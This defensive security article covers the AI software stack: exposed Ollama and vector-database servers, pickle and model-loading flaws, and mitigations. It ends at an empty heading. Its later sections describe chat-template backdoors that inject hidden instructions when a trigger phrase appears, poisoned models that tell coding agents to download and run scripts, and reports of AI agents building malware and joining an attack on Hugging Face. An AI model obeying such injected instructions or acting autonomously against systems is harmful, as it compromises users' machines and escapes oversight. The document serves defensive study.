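# Securing the software that runs AI systems: inference servers, training frameworks and vector databases

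## What the software stack contains and what an attacker can gain from it

An AI system consists of a trained model and a good deal of ordinary software, which engineers call the software stack. Separate programs in the stack train the model, load it onto processors and run it, receive users' requests, and look up documents. Most providers, meaning organisations that build or operate AI systems and offer them to others, write only a small part of the stack themselves and take the rest from open-source projects. *Securing the AI Agent* (Yang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), a report from Tencent's Zhuque security laboratory, describes much of the stack's software as young, quick to change and often maintained by small teams with limited security expertise.

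To secure the stack, a provider has to know what each part does, what it holds and who can send data to it. A user's question to a chatbot passes through about half of the parts, and a training job uses most of the others.

### A question to a chatbot

Suppose an employee asks a company's chatbot how many days of leave carry over into next year. The model was not trained on the company's leave policy, so the chatbot uses retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), which looks up relevant documents and gives them to the model with the question.

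The question often goes first to a gateway, a program that forwards requests to several models or providers and holds the keys for them. *Flama* (2026), a paper on a related kind of framework, describes LiteLLM, a common gateway, as converting between the request formats of OpenAI, Anthropic, Ollama and others without running a model itself. A gateway needs no expensive hardware, but each of its keys gives access to a paid account, and every prompt and answer passes through it.

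The question goes from the gateway to an embedding model. An embedding is a list of numbers that represents the meaning of a text or image, and texts with similar meanings have embeddings that lie close together. Many embedding models are small and public, so the model is rarely worth stealing. But every question reaches it in plain text, so an attacker who compromises it could read them.

The embedding then serves as a query to a vector database, such as Chroma, Milvus, Qdrant or Weaviate, which stores embeddings and finds those closest to the query. *Towards Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Mu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) describes how documents enter the database beforehand. A program cuts the documents into chunks, an embedding model turns each chunk into a vector, and the database stores the vectors with an index that links them to the original text. When the question arrives, the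 database compares its embedding with the stored ones, for instance by the angle between the vectors, and returns the nearest few chunks. A second model may put these in a better order before the application combines them with the question in a single prompt. The company now has a second copy of its leave policy and any other documents it loaded, often outside the system that controls who may read the originals.

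The prompt goes to an inference server, software that loads a trained model onto processors and uses it to answer requests. vLLM, SGLang, NVIDIA Triton and Ollama are widely used, as is llama.cpp on personal computers. *A First Look at Bugs in LLM Inference Engines* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes the design these programs share. On startup, the server loads the model's weights, which are the numbers set during training, and opens a network port. For each request, it reads the prompt and settings, creates a job, and splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It then generates the reply one token at a time and converts the tokens back into text.

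Each new token depends on all the tokens before it. To avoid processing the same text twice, the server stores intermediate results in the KV (key-value) cache, which holds a set of key and value vectors for every token at every layer of the model. Singh (2026), in *The KV Cache Is the New Memory Wall*, calculates the size for Llama-3-70B, an open model from Meta. It has 80 layers, and each layer stores eight keys and eight values per token, each made up of 128 two-byte numbers. That makes 2 × 80 × 8 × 128 × 2 = 327,680 bytes per token, or 42 GB for a text of 128,000 tokens. The weights take another 140 GB, while one common type of processor has 80 GB of memory.

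These sizes explain many of the security problems described later. A large model does not fit on one processor, so providers split it across several, often in different machines that constantly exchange data over a network. Memory is also scarce, so servers reuse the cache across requests. If two prompts begin with the same text, such as the chatbot's standing instructions, the server computes that part once. When several customers, or tenants, share a server, data derived from one tenant's prompts can stay in memory while the server works for the next.

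The answer returns to the employee through the gateway. Liu and colleagues also list loggers among the usual parts of an engine. Depending on the settings, some record of the exchange may therefore remain after the employee closes the window.

### A fine-tuning job

Fine-tuning means training an existing model further on a provider's own examples. A developer writes a training program and submits it to a scheduler, often Ray, which finds free machines and starts the program on them. The program usually uses PyTorch for the numerical work. With packages such as LLaMA-Factory, the developer doesn't have to write most of the program.

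A scheduler exists to run other people's programs. Ray's *Security*, the developers' guidance for operators, explains that Ray runs a tuning experiment and the installation of a hidden backdoor in the same way. The machines in such a cluster hold the base model's weights and the training examples, which may be customer conversations or medical notes. They also hold the credentials the job uses to fetch both, and contain some of the most expensive hardware the provider owns or rents.

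The training program saves the weights to a file at intervals and saves the finished model at the end. The file goes to an internal store or a public platform such as Hugging Face, and then to an inference server, which loads it and uses it to answer questions.

### How reading a file can run a program

Saving a model means turning objects in a program's memory into bytes. Deserialization is the reverse step, turning stored or transmitted bytes back into program objects, and with some formats it can run code. Pickle, Python's built-in format for saving objects, is one of these, and machine-learning developers have long used it for model files. In Python's *pickle*, the official documentation, the language's developers warn readers to unpickle only data that they trust. The danger comes from the way the format works:

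1. When Python saves an object, it writes the object's data into the file. It leaves out the code of any function or class that the object depends on and writes only the name.
2. Some objects need a special procedure to rebuild them. For these the file contains the name of a function and the arguments to call it with.
3. When Python reads the file, it finds the function of that name in the software already on the machine and calls it with those arguments.
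4. By default Python accepts any name. A forger can therefore enter the function that passes commands to the operating system, with a command of the forger's choice as its argument.

The command runs while Python is still reading the pickle file, so a check on the loaded object comes too late. The file does not have to contain anything that looks like a program, because the dangerous function is already part of Python. The documentation demonstrates this with one short, harmless line of data that prints a greeting through the operating system. JSON, a plain text format for numbers, words and lists, has no such mechanism, and reading an untrusted JSON file does not in itself run anything. Developers know about the problem, but pickle is still in use. *Securing the AI Supply Chain* (2025), a study of security issues that developers raised in AI projects, includes repeated warnings on one image-generating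 model's page that pickle is "inherently insecure".

Programs also send pickles over networks. Ray extensively uses a variant called cloudpickle to move objects between machines, so a message can do everything that a pickle file can. Anyone who can send such a message from another machine has remote code execution, which means they can run programs of their choice on someone else's machine. This is the worst common outcome for most components in the stack, because the attacker's program can read every key, document and weight file that the component could read.

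Most published flaws have a CVE number, which identifies the flaw in a public catalogue, and a CVSS score, which rates its severity from 0 to 10. The score depends heavily on the attacker's location on the network. OSV's *Remote Code Execution Vulnerability in vLLM Multi-Node Cluster Configuration*, an entry in a database of flaws in open-source software, describes a flaw in an older vLLM engine when it runs across several machines. The flaw is rated 8.0, which counts as high, assuming an attacker on the same or an adjacent network who already has some limited access. For an attacker anywhere on the internet, with all else equal, the score would be 8.8. The maintainers decided not to fix the flaw because the old engine had been off by default for some time and the change would have been invasive. They advised anyone still running it across several machines to keep those machines on a secure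 network.

### The trusted network

That advice rests on an assumption behind many of these tools, that everything on the network around them can be trusted. *InferD* (Hammouchi and Lenzini, 2026) argues that this assumption causes much of the exposure of AI services, because developers design for a trusted network and leave the operator to provide one. vLLM's guide for operators, *Security*, calls all communication between machines "insecure by default". PyTorch's component for distributed work, which vLLM relies on, accepts connections from anywhere, has no login and sends its messages unencrypted.

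Developers have respectable reasons for relying on an isolated network to secure this software. PyTorch's developers left out authorization to improve performance, which matters when processors exchange data at every step of a calculation. A login gives Ray limited protection, because anyone with access can run any code. Ray has offered token login since version 2.52.0, but its developers say it should supplement network isolation, not replace it. The network may well be isolated in a well-run data centre. However, safe use depends on that isolation, which the software generally does not check and which can fail without anyone noticing.

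Operators often remove the default protection. Ollama, as installed, accepts connections only from the machine it runs on. To let colleagues use it, an operator follows the documentation and opens it to every network the machine is on, which can include the internet if there is no firewall. A survey that Hammouchi and Lenzini cite counted 320,102 publicly reachable services for language models, many of which had no login.

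In other cases the software opens more than the operator asked for. vLLM had a service for passing KV cache data between machines, and operators could set the private address it should listen on. According to OSV, PyTorch opened the port on all of the machine's network interfaces regardless of that setting. Anyone who reached the service could send it malicious serialized data and take control of the server. Operators who relied on the setting without isolating the machines as vLLM's documentation advises left the port exposed without knowing it.

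An attacker can also use an inference server to reach other services on its internal network. A server that accepts images may fetch them from a web address in the user's request. In an attack known as server-side request forgery, the user supplies an internal address, and the server contacts a service that outsiders can't reach directly. A firewall that only blocks connections from outside doesn't prevent this, because the server is already inside the network.

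Authorized users of the network can also be a risk. Google Cloud offers a way to run several teams' Ray clusters on shared machines, but warns that the separation is sufficient only for trusted code and for teams that trust each other with their data. vLLM's maintainers likewise treat an entire Ray cluster as one zone of trust. In some multi-machine setups, vLLM copies nearly all of the main process's environment variables, including access tokens, to every worker machine unless the operator lists exceptions. A single careless or hostile user of the cluster can then expose those tokens.

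### Targets and attackers

What an intruder gains depends on the component.

| Component | What control of it gives an attacker |
|---|---|
| Gateway | Use of the provider's paid accounts; the text of prompts and answers |
| Vector database | The stored documents; a way to plant text that the model will receive as reference material |
| Inference server | Free processor time; the weights; users' prompts; the power to stop the service or change the model |
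| Training cluster | A large pool of processors; training data; credentials; a chance to alter a model before release |
| Store of model files | Copies of the models; where the files are pickles, code execution on each machine that loads them |

Criminals looking for computing power or keys don't need to care which provider they attack. Hammouchi and Lenzini ran a honeypot, a decoy that imitates real services and runs nothing it receives, on a single server for eight weeks between May and July 2026. The first probes arrived within hours, and the decoy recorded 24,192 requests from 2,342 addresses in total. Most of this traffic was cataloguing servers: 71% of the addresses sent one request and never returned, nearly two thirds of the requests were only for the front page or the list of models, and a substantial share of the addresses belonged to known scanning services.

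In a small but more serious part of the traffic, three addresses sent 601 requests to the imitation LiteLLM gateway, each carrying a program that would have searched the machine for keys to OpenAI, Anthropic, Amazon's and Microsoft's clouds and many other services. A second version, able to search in more places, appeared three days after the first, so somebody was evidently still developing it. The requests show that attackers have built tools specifically for this software and that a gateway's keys are a target in their own right. Data from one server cannot establish how common such attacks are, and Hammouchi and Lenzini do not claim otherwise.

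Attackers who steal data or weights choose their targets more carefully. A provider that runs an unmodified open model loses little if someone steals the weights, because anyone can download them. It has more to lose if someone steals its fine-tuned versions or the documents in its vector database. For a company that trained its own model, the weights may be the most valuable thing it owns.

Other tenants start from a better position than either group because the provider has given them an account, so neither a firewall nor a login stops them. In *Continuous Discovery of Vulnerabilities in LLM Serving Systems with Fuzzing*, Zhao, Zhao and colleagues (2026) assumed the attacker was an ordinary customer who sends only valid requests to a shared server. They tested vLLM and SGLang with many overlapping requests and found 15 potential flaws, 10 of which the developers have confirmed. In some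 cases, data from one request contaminated the answer to another.

A compromised supplier is similarly dangerous because the provider installs its software willingly. Yang and colleagues point to widely used gateway libraries, where one tampered release can put malicious code in the path of every request. Even honest suppliers repeat each other's mistakes because developers keep rebuilding the same functions. In *Hunting Vulnerability Variants in AI Infra*, Dong, Chen and colleagues (2026) found similar flaws recurring across the 688 projects they examined.

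AI agents, programs in which a model plans and carries out actions by itself, may attack with or without a person's instructions. Hammouchi and Lenzini built part of their decoy to record such agents, but they got little evidence from eight weeks of traffic. However, METR, an independent evaluator of AI systems, reports in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that about 700 agents run by OpenAI took part in an attack on Hugging Face in July 2026.

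## Taking an inventory and finding which services are open to the internet

Many providers don't know exactly what they run. Sabin's *Companies are building with AI* (2026) reports that Censys, a company that scans the public internet, found nearly 268,000 systems running any of 44 AI-related products in July 2026, up from roughly 164,000 in October 2025. Censys's chief executive told Sabin that companies were struggling to keep track of their software even before employees started building their own AI applications. A provider therefore needs to list what it runs, scan its own addresses from outside its network, and compare the two.

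### Making the list

The inventory needs an entry for every running copy of a component, because two copies of the same program can have different versions and settings. Each entry should give:

- the version, to check against published flaws;
- the owner, meaning a named person who can update the program or switch it off;
- the ports, which are the numbered channels on which the program accepts connections, and whether outsiders should be able to reach them;
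- the secrets it holds, such as passwords and keys to paid accounts;
- the login settings, and when somebody last tested them.

Asking each team for a list of its services is a start, but people forget things. On a Linux machine, the `ss` command shows which ports are open and which programs opened them. Bills from cloud companies help find rented machines that no team mentioned. *Offene Ollama-Server tragen oft fremde Spuren* (Cornelißen, 2026), a German guide to checking Ollama servers, warns about rented servers set up only for a test.

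The secrets a server holds often matter more than its size. n8n, a tool that connects AI models to services such as Slack and Google Drive, stores the credentials for everything it connects, so a small n8n server may deserve attention before a large inference server that holds only a public model. *Three In Four Exposed n8n Servers Run A Release With A Critical Flaw* (Hinton, 2026) reports that Censys found 113,926 n8n servers facing the internet, more than twice as many as the next product. Versions also go out of date quickly. The median exposed n8n server was 103 releases behind, or about four months.

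### Secondary ports

Most components open more ports than the one that receives users' requests. Some ports carry traffic between machines, such as those used by ZeroMQ sockets in an inference cluster. A Ray cluster also has a port for accepting jobs. Other ports serve debugging pages or metrics for monitoring software.

Operators easily overlook metrics ports. NVIDIA's DCGM Exporter publishes the temperature, memory use and errors of a machine's GPUs, the processors that run most AI models, usually on port 9400. An attacker can use these readings to choose which machines to target. In four scans between March and May 2026, the security firm Lava found more than 2,000 servers that published them to the internet without requiring a login (Markovic, 2026, *High-severity NVIDIA vulnerability lets unauthenticated attackers crash GPU monitoring*). Together, the servers had over 12,000 GPUs, which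 Lava valued at about $100 million.

About a quarter of the servers also exposed debugging pages, and enough simultaneous requests to these pages could crash the monitoring program. Lava's researchers found the same pages when they started NVIDIA's official package without changing anything. An operator could therefore have exposed them without turning them on, and a review of the operator's own settings would not have found the problem.

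When hardware is rented, either the provider or the customer may be responsible for an exposed port. Voltage Park, which rents out GPUs, had 71 of the exposed exporters on its network and confirmed that its customers had installed all of them.

### Scanning from outside

The scan has to start from another network, because a machine behind the firewall may reach ports that outsiders cannot. Cornelißen suggests using a phone's mobile connection, with any VPN switched off. A provider should scan only addresses it is responsible for.

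Cisco lists the usual ports for several inference servers, including 11434 for Ollama, 8000 for vLLM, 8000 or 8080 for llama.cpp, and 1234 for LM Studio. These are enough for a first check, but Censys' earlier study *Ollama Drama* found more than a quarter of exposed Ollama servers on other ports. A full scan should therefore cover all 65,535 ports, as well as IPv6 addresses, domain names, and any proxies or tunnels that forward traffic from outside.

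A service on an open port may still require a login, so the next step is to test for one. For Ollama, the tester requests the list of models at `/api/tags`. If the server returns a list, even an empty one, anyone can use its interface. In its research, the security company Intruder also sent servers the prompt "Hello" to see whether a model would reply. If the request times out, the server may still be reachable by another route.

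The results can contradict a firewall rule that looks correct. Many operators run Ollama in Docker, which packages software into containers. The example command in Ollama's documentation opens port 11434 to other machines, and Docker routes the traffic around `ufw`, a common Linux firewall tool, so the port can stay open to the internet even after an operator blocks it in `ufw`. Cornelißen explains that publishing the port only on 127.0.0.1, the address a machine uses to reach itself, fixes this. Docker versions before 28.0.0 can still let in other machines on the same local network, so they also need an update.

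The provider then compares the scan with the inventory:

| Inventory | Scan from outside | Next step |
|---|---|---|
| No entry | A port answers | Block the port and find out who started the service |
| Internal service | The port answers | Check the listening address, the container settings and the firewall |
| Public service with a login | It answers without one | Take it offline until the login works |
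| Public service with a login | It demands the login | Check the version, and the machine's other ports |

After each repair, running the same scan again from outside shows whether the change worked. New services appear all the time, so the provider also needs to repeat the whole comparison regularly.

### What scans of the whole internet have found

Security companies run similar scans across the internet. Most sell protection, so they benefit from alarming numbers, but several describe their methods in enough detail for a reader to judge the results.

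Paganini (2026) reports in *The AI Supply Chain Has a Security Problem* that researchers at Mysterium VPN found 36,769 exposed AI endpoints in September 2026. Only 2% had an HTTP authentication gate, which refuses web requests without credentials. The other 98% may not all have been open to everyone, because some applications use their own login page instead.

According to Cornelißen, the security company Rapid7 scanned for open Ollama servers on 10 November 2026, found 7,675, and read their lists of models. On 4,209 of them (54.8%), it found entries that it interpreted as added by strangers. For example, the lists on 3,091 servers contained marker names, some of which included the server's own address, and the lists on 1,817 servers contained models loaded from a bare numerical address. When a server fetches a model from an attacker's address, the attacker learns that the server accepts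 commands and can connect to outside systems.

Fewer surveys cover vector databases. UpGuard (2025) found 1,170 reachable Chroma databases in April 2025. Its researchers requested a list of the collections in each database, then their contents. Of the 1,170 databases, 406 returned some data, and the rest required a login or were empty. Most of the 406 were simple experiments, but one held customer-support conversations, apparently from a company that served online shops, and another leaked personal information about people who create content for the design company Canva.

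LeakIX's *What We Found Scanning the Internet in 2026*, published in February, gives no count for vector databases but describes a Qdrant database that required no login and held more than a hundred pages of internal documents about uranium mining. Raw counts are a poor measure of harm because exposing one such database can do more damage than exposing hundreds of abandoned experiments.

### Why the counts differ

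Published counts of exposed Ollama servers range from about 1,100 to more than 300,000. Much of the difference comes from how long the researchers looked. *Silent Brothers*, a joint study by SentinelLABS and Censys, counted 175,108 servers seen at least once over 293 days. Of these, 36% appeared only once, while a core of about 23,000 produced most of the observations. More than half of the servers were on telephone and home internet networks, where addresses often change, so the study may have counted some machines more than once.

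A short search finds far fewer servers. Tailscale describes how Cisco's Talos team used Shodan, a search engine for internet-connected devices, to find just over 1,100 servers, most of them within ten minutes. AI Productivity's *25,000 Ollama Servers Left Open to the Internet, 30% in the EU* compares that search with a count of roughly 25,000 in April 2026 and reports a 22-fold increase in seven months. The two searches were too different to support that conclusion. Comparing Rapid7's November scan with the April count in the same way would suggest that more than two thirds of the servers had disappeared by April.

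The highest figure comes from the security company Cyera, and ThaiCERT's *Critical Vulnerability in Ollama May Expose Over 300,000 Publicly Accessible Instances* (2026) repeats it in a warning about a newly published flaw. Excluding Cisco's quick search, the other counts of servers online at a given time range from about 8,000 to 25,000, and SentinelLABS's core is also in that range. That range is probably a better guide to how many Ollama servers an attacker can use on an ordinary day. Counts that cover more products are higher. n8n and the AI agent OpenClaw, which are neither inference servers nor vector databases, account for nearly two thirds of Censys's 268,000 systems.

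Any count of exposed servers includes some decoys and some servers with nothing to steal. According to Ransomfeed's *I server Ollama esposti mostrano segni di attività non autorizzate*, Rapid7 advised leaving likely decoys out of exposure statistics. Only about 20% of the servers Cisco found had models ready to use, although the rest might still have accepted an upload from a stranger.

Relying on version numbers causes further errors. LeakIX explains that a scanner will wrongly flag a repaired server that still reports its old version, and will miss a flawed one that hides its version behind a custom message. Censys could read the version of 89% of the n8n servers, and 76% of those ran a release with at least one critical flaw. Excluding flaws that need particular settings to work barely changed the result. Censys did not test whether anyone could break into the servers.

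### What strangers do with open servers

Most visitors to exposed AI services only check what is running. *What we learned running an LLM Honeypot network* (Lenhard, 2026) describes 14 decoys that the fraud-detection company Vectoral set up in late October 2026 to imitate LiteLLM, vLLM and Ollama. The first malicious request arrived within five hours. Over four weeks the decoys received 426,832 requests from 11,312 addresses. About three quarters only asked for model lists or versions or checked whether the service was responding, much like the traffic that Hammouchi and Lenzini recorded. Only 5.8% tried to use a model without permission. Many of these requests were tests, such as a riddle about a farmer's sheep with numbers that changed each time, so that a decoy with a stored answer would fail.

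Visitors who return to an open server mostly want to use its model at someone else's expense, which security researchers call LLMjacking. Sysdig describes an attacker who connected a hacking tool to an open Ollama server. The attacker didn't need to exploit a software flaw because the server accepted requests from anyone. Such a tool may need hundreds of responses from a model, which a commercial provider would limit and bill for, but an open server provides them without a quota or charge.

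Symantec recorded a more ambitious case in the summer of 2026. *Hackers hijack exposed AI models to launch cyberattacks at victims' expense* (Markovic, 2026) reports that attackers sent their agent's complete instructions to a Symantec decoy, expecting a real model to carry them out. The instructions told the model to look for new targets, steal databases and passwords, and install programs that mine cryptocurrency. It could take up to 100,000 steps without a person's approval. The owner of a real server would have paid for the computing, and investigators might have traced the attacks to that owner first.

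Some thieves resell the access. HackingPassion describes a marketplace that used stolen servers to offer models from more than 30 providers at 40 to 60% below the normal price. An open Ollama server can also list models that run in Ollama's cloud, and if the owner has signed in, a stranger may be able to use them on the owner's paid account. Rapid7 found such entries on 79% of the open servers. It sent no prompts, so it couldn't tell how many owners had signed in, and it found no successful abuse of an account.

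Other attackers want the servers' processing power. Tom's Hardware's *Cryptomining malware used poetry to infect more than 3,400 servers, researchers say* (2026) describes PoeLLM, malware that mines cryptocurrency on infected servers and uses them to find and attack others. Researchers at the network company Lumen have tracked it since April 2026. Most of the victims appeared to run vulnerable versions of AI software such as LiteLLM and Ollama. The most likely way into the LiteLLM servers was a flaw that LiteLLM's developers had fixed in April, so updating the software might have protected those servers.

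Attackers can also change what a server does. Ollama's interface lets a caller create, copy, delete and download models, and the insecurestack newsletter's *EU's exposed AI infrastructure* points out that the owner may not notice. Some visitors to Vectoral's decoys tried to replace the model. Lenhard warns that an attacker who controls a model's answers could break into a developer's machine by altering the commands the model sends to the developer's tools.

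About 40 other requests were attempts to create a "model" from a system file, such as the one that holds encrypted passwords. Rapid7 saw traces of similar attempts on 55 real servers. These attempts resembled an attack on a flaw that Ollama's developers fixed in version 0.1.34, but Rapid7 didn't know which versions the servers ran or whether any attempt had succeeded.

### When a server has been open

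An operator who finds an open Ollama server should compare its model list with what the team installed. Numerical addresses and words such as "beacon" or "probe" in a model's name are suspicious. A clean list proves little, because an intruder can delete entries. If nobody can explain an entry, Rapid7 advises treating the server as compromised. Cornelißen recommends these steps:

1. Disconnect the server, and copy the model list, the logs and if possible the disk before deleting anything.
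2. From a clean machine, replace every password and key that the server could read.
3. If the server was signed in to an Ollama account, revoke its key and look for unfamiliar use.
4. Rebuild the server, and check the old settings before using them again.
5. Check the systems connected to it.

The last step matters because 28% of the open servers also had embedding models, and Rapid7 suspects that many of these belonged to RAG systems with internal documents. If European law requires the operator to report the incident as a personal data breach, the operator generally has 72 hours after learning of it to do so.

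If no other machine needs the rebuilt server, Ollama's default of accepting only local connections is enough. If colleagues need it, the operator can put it behind a VPN or a proxy that requires a login. Ollama's documentation includes an example nginx proxy configuration, but it only forwards requests, so the operator has to add the login.

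## Loading a model file without running an attacker's code

A public model usually comes as a folder of files, which Hugging Face calls a repository. The largest files hold the weights, and `config.json` describes the model's design. A chat template formats each conversation as text for the model, and some repositories also include Python programs. The publisher controls all of these files and can hide code in several of them.

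On 24 November 2026, a new Hugging Face account published a fake model built to run the attacker's code in three ways. ThreatRoundup's *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys* (2026) describes the security company JFrog's findings. The configuration file pointed to the attacker's Python files, two weight files were malicious pickles, and the chat template was designed to break out of the program that processes it. The code collected passwords and keys and uploaded them to the attacker's repository. An AI agent had built the model and leaked its own keys when it tested the code on its own machine. Hugging Face disabled the account's 13 repositories the same day, and JFrog found no other victims.

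The default settings of current versions of PyTorch and Transformers, Hugging Face's library for running models, would have blocked all three routes. But both have had flaws that let code run despite those settings, and other programs that load models sometimes lack the protections or turn them off.

### Pickled weights and the `weights_only` option

A pickled weight file can make Python run any function the file names, but the format is still common. *PickleBall* (Kellas, Li and colleagues, 2025) found that 44.9% of Hugging Face repositories with at least 1,000 downloads a month contained pickled models in March 2025. Of the 100 most downloaded models, 29 were available only as pickle files.

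In 2022, PyTorch's developers added a `weights_only` option to `torch.load`, the function that reads PyTorch's files. With the option on, a restricted reader processes the pickle and accepts only a short list of functions and classes that PyTorch needs to rebuild tensors (the arrays of numbers that hold the weights). If the pickle refers to any other function or class, the reader stops with an error. The option has been on by default since version 2.6.

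The short list also blocks harmless models. Kellas and colleagues checked 1,426 repositories that offered only pickles, and 219 (15.4%) had at least one model that the restricted reader would reject. Many of the rejected functions came from major libraries such as NumPy. To avoid complaints, some developers turn off the restricted reader in their own software. The text-analysis library flair does this, so anyone who loads a model through it loses the protection without changing any setting.

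Researcher Ji'an Zhou has found two serious flaws in the option itself. The first, CVE-2025-32434, became public in April 2025. According to OSV's *PyTorch* (2025), a file could run commands even with `weights_only=True`, which was described as safe in PyTorch's documentation. BeyondMachines' *Critical remote code execution flaw reported in PyTorch Framework* gives the flaw a severity score of 9.3. Version 2.6.0 fixed it, but users of older versions were still exposed even if they had turned the option on.

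OSV's *PyTorch Vulnerable to Remote Code Execution via Untrusted Checkpoint Files* (2026) describes the second flaw, CVE-2026-24747, from January 2026. A pickle contains instructions that fill in objects, such as one that adds an entry to a dictionary. The restricted reader carried out that instruction even on objects that were not dictionaries, which could overwrite other parts of the program's memory. The reader also failed to check that a file contained as much data as it declared. Either mistake could let an attacker run code without getting a forbidden function past the list. Version 2.10.0 fixed both, so it is the oldest version a provider should use to open an unfamiliar pickle.

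Two reports from July 2026 describe ways around the option. *ShadowPickle* (Pradhan, Nambiar and Soremekun, 2026) replaced one of the permitted classes, Python's `OrderedDict`, with a version that runs commands. The restricted reader checks only the class's name, and it stopped 39 of 1,000 such files. But the attack works only if the victim has already installed the attacker's package, which may itself have given the attacker control of the machine. The practical risk is that some model pages tell users to install a list of packages, and users do so without reading it.

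In the other report, CERT/CC, a centre at Carnegie Mellon University that coordinates the disclosure of software flaws, warned that SGLang can turn the option off by falling back to `weights_only=False` when it updates a model from `.bin` files. An up-to-date copy of PyTorch doesn't prevent this. No patch was available when CERT/CC published the flaw, CVE-2026-15976, on 30 July. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-15976* (2026), an entry from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, lists versions up to and including 0.5.15 as vulnerable. Operators can keep `.bin` files off their SGLang servers and block access to the update function. They should also search the source code of every program that loads models for `weights_only=False`.

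### Memory errors in file readers

Memory errors like the one from January 2026 can occur with any file format, including formats that cannot carry code. A model file usually contains a table that gives the size and position of each tensor. The program reserves memory according to the table and copies the tensor's numbers into that memory. If a forged table understates a tensor's size and the program doesn't check it against the data, the copy can overwrite neighbouring memory. An attacker who controls what is written there may be able to take over the program.

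llama.cpp and other programs written in C or C++ need particular care, because those languages do not check such limits automatically. The main defences are to install updates promptly and to open unfamiliar files first on a machine with nothing worth stealing. If a program crashes while loading a new model, the operator should find out why before trying again.

### Python files in the repository

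Developers often publish a new kind of model before Transformers supports its design, so they add Python files to the repository. The `auto_map` entry in `config.json` specifies which ones Transformers should use. Transformers is supposed to run these files only if the user sets `trust_remote_code=True`, which gives the publisher's code the same access to the machine as any other program the user runs. Providers can't always avoid this setting. SGLang's documentation warns that some reranking models, which sort documents by relevance, may require it.

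Users who leave the setting off expect that no code from the repository will run. In 2026, researchers found several cases in which it did:

- **A hidden reference to another repository.** In Transformers before version 5.3.0, a field in `config.json` called `_attn_implementation_internal` could name a second repository, and the library would download and run code from it. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-4372* (2026) rates the flaw as critical. SiliconANGLE's *Critical Hugging Face Transformers flaw ran attacker code* (2026) reports that the ordinary loading command was enough to trigger it. The code could then reach cloud credentials and other keys on the machine, as Underhill (2026) explains in *Malicious Hugging Face Models Could Trigger Remote Code Execution*.
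- **A setting under the attacker's control.** OSV's *Policy Bypass in LightGlue Nested Config Resolution in huggingface/transformers* (2026) describes a flaw in how Transformers 5.2.0 loaded one family of models. A value in the model's own configuration file overrode the user's choice, so the attacker could simply turn the protection off.
- **A check in the wrong place.** Diffusers, Hugging Face's library for image-generating models, looked for custom code at one point and loaded it at another. Mascellino (2026), in *Bugs in Hugging Face Diffusers Bypass Custom Code Safeguard*, reports three flaws that the security company Zafran traced to this gap.

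The Diffusers flaws show how small such a gap can be. If the user did not name a custom program, the loader turned Python's empty value, `None`, into a filename and looked for `None.py`. The security check never looked for that file, so an attacker only had to include it. Another flaw came from the roughly 0.3 seconds between two downloads. The library checked the configuration after the first, so an attacker who changed the repository before the second could add unchecked code. Version 0.38.0, released on 1 May 2026, moved the check to the step that loads the code.

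Transformers had a related problem, but the code did not run immediately. CERT/CC's *Hugging Face Transformers library writes remote code to disk* (2026) explains that versions 4.49.0 to 5.8.1 could save a Python file from the repository before asking the user for permission. If the user refused, the library did not run the file but left it in a local cache, where a later load of a trusted model might use it. No patch was available on 1 September, and CERT/CC advised users to inspect or clear the cache at `~/.cache/huggingface/modules`.

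A provider that needs a model's Python files should have a programmer read them and then pin the download to one commit, a permanent version of the repository. Otherwise, the publisher can replace the code after the review. The pin doesn't apply to code in a second repository, such as the one in the `config.json` flaw. If servers load models from a local folder and can't connect to Hugging Face, a download from a second repository will fail.

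### Chat templates

A chat model receives each conversation as one text. The chat template adds markers that show where the instructions and each person's messages begin. The template is a small program written in Jinja2, and the inference server runs it for every request. The GGUF format, which llama.cpp and LM Studio use, stores the template in the same file as the weights.

A Jinja2 template can read the properties of Python objects. In the ordinary template engine, a template can follow these properties from a harmless object to Python's internal functions, and from there to the operating system. A sandboxed engine blocks access to those internals.

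SGLang used the ordinary engine for its reranking function. CERT/CC published the flaw, CVE-2026-5760, on 20 April 2026, and The Hacker News gives it a severity score of 9.8. An attack would proceed as follows:

1. The attacker publishes a GGUF file with code in its template. The template also includes a phrase that makes SGLang treat the model as a Qwen3 reranker.
2. A provider downloads the file and loads it into SGLang. The code does not run yet.
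3. Someone sends an ordinary request to the reranking address, `/v1/rerank`.
4. SGLang processes the template with the ordinary engine, and the attacker's code runs with the server's permissions.

A test that only loads the model, or only chats with it, would therefore miss the attack. CERT/CC recommended replacing `jinja2.Environment()` with the sandboxed engine, `ImmutableSandboxedEnvironment`. SGLang's maintainers had not replied when the flaw became public, but according to Wiz's *CVE-2026-5760*, they merged the change on 29 April and included it in version 0.5.11. An operator can confirm the fix by checking which engine `serving_rerank.py` uses. Version 0.5.11 still has the `weights_only` problem from July.

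In 2024, a flaw in `llama_cpp_python`, a package for running GGUF models from Python, also let templates run code (CVE-2024-34359). The Hacker News gives it a severity score of 9.7 and notes that the developers have fixed it. vLLM's developers fixed a template flaw in late 2025 (CVE-2025-61620), but its score of 6.5 is well below what a server takeover would normally receive. Each project has its own code for processing templates, so a fix in one doesn't protect the others.

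Sandboxing also can't stop a template from adding text to the conversation, because templates are designed to add text. In *Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates*, Fogel and colleagues (2026) wrote templates that inserted hidden instructions whenever a user's message contained a trigger phrase. Across 18 models and four inference engines, the triggered instructions reduced factual accuracy from 90% to 15% on average. Without the trigger, the models performed normally. In tests with AI agents, the templates also changed which tools the agents used, and none of the benchmarks' defences against injected instructions stopped the attack. *BadTemplate* (2026) describes a similar attack that adds an instruction after the operator's own, again without any training.

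Attackers already use this method. *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims* (Düzgün, 2026) describes a scan of all 3.27 million public model repositories on 26 November 2026, which found five malicious GGUF models with 2,428 downloads in total. Two came from an account called Mir2k and hid a Windows remote-control program after the last tensor, where inference software never reads. On the day of the scan, the attacker changed both models' templates so that every reply would start with a command that unpacks and runs the program, but a user still had to copy and run that command.

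The other three models targeted coding agents that can run commands on their own. ThreatRoundup's *Poisoned AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a RAT* (2026) reports that the trigger was "What is", so an ordinary question could set off the attack. The template then instructed the agent to download and run a script. A scan detects only the techniques it checks for, so there may be more poisoned models than the five found among millions.

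### What safetensors protects

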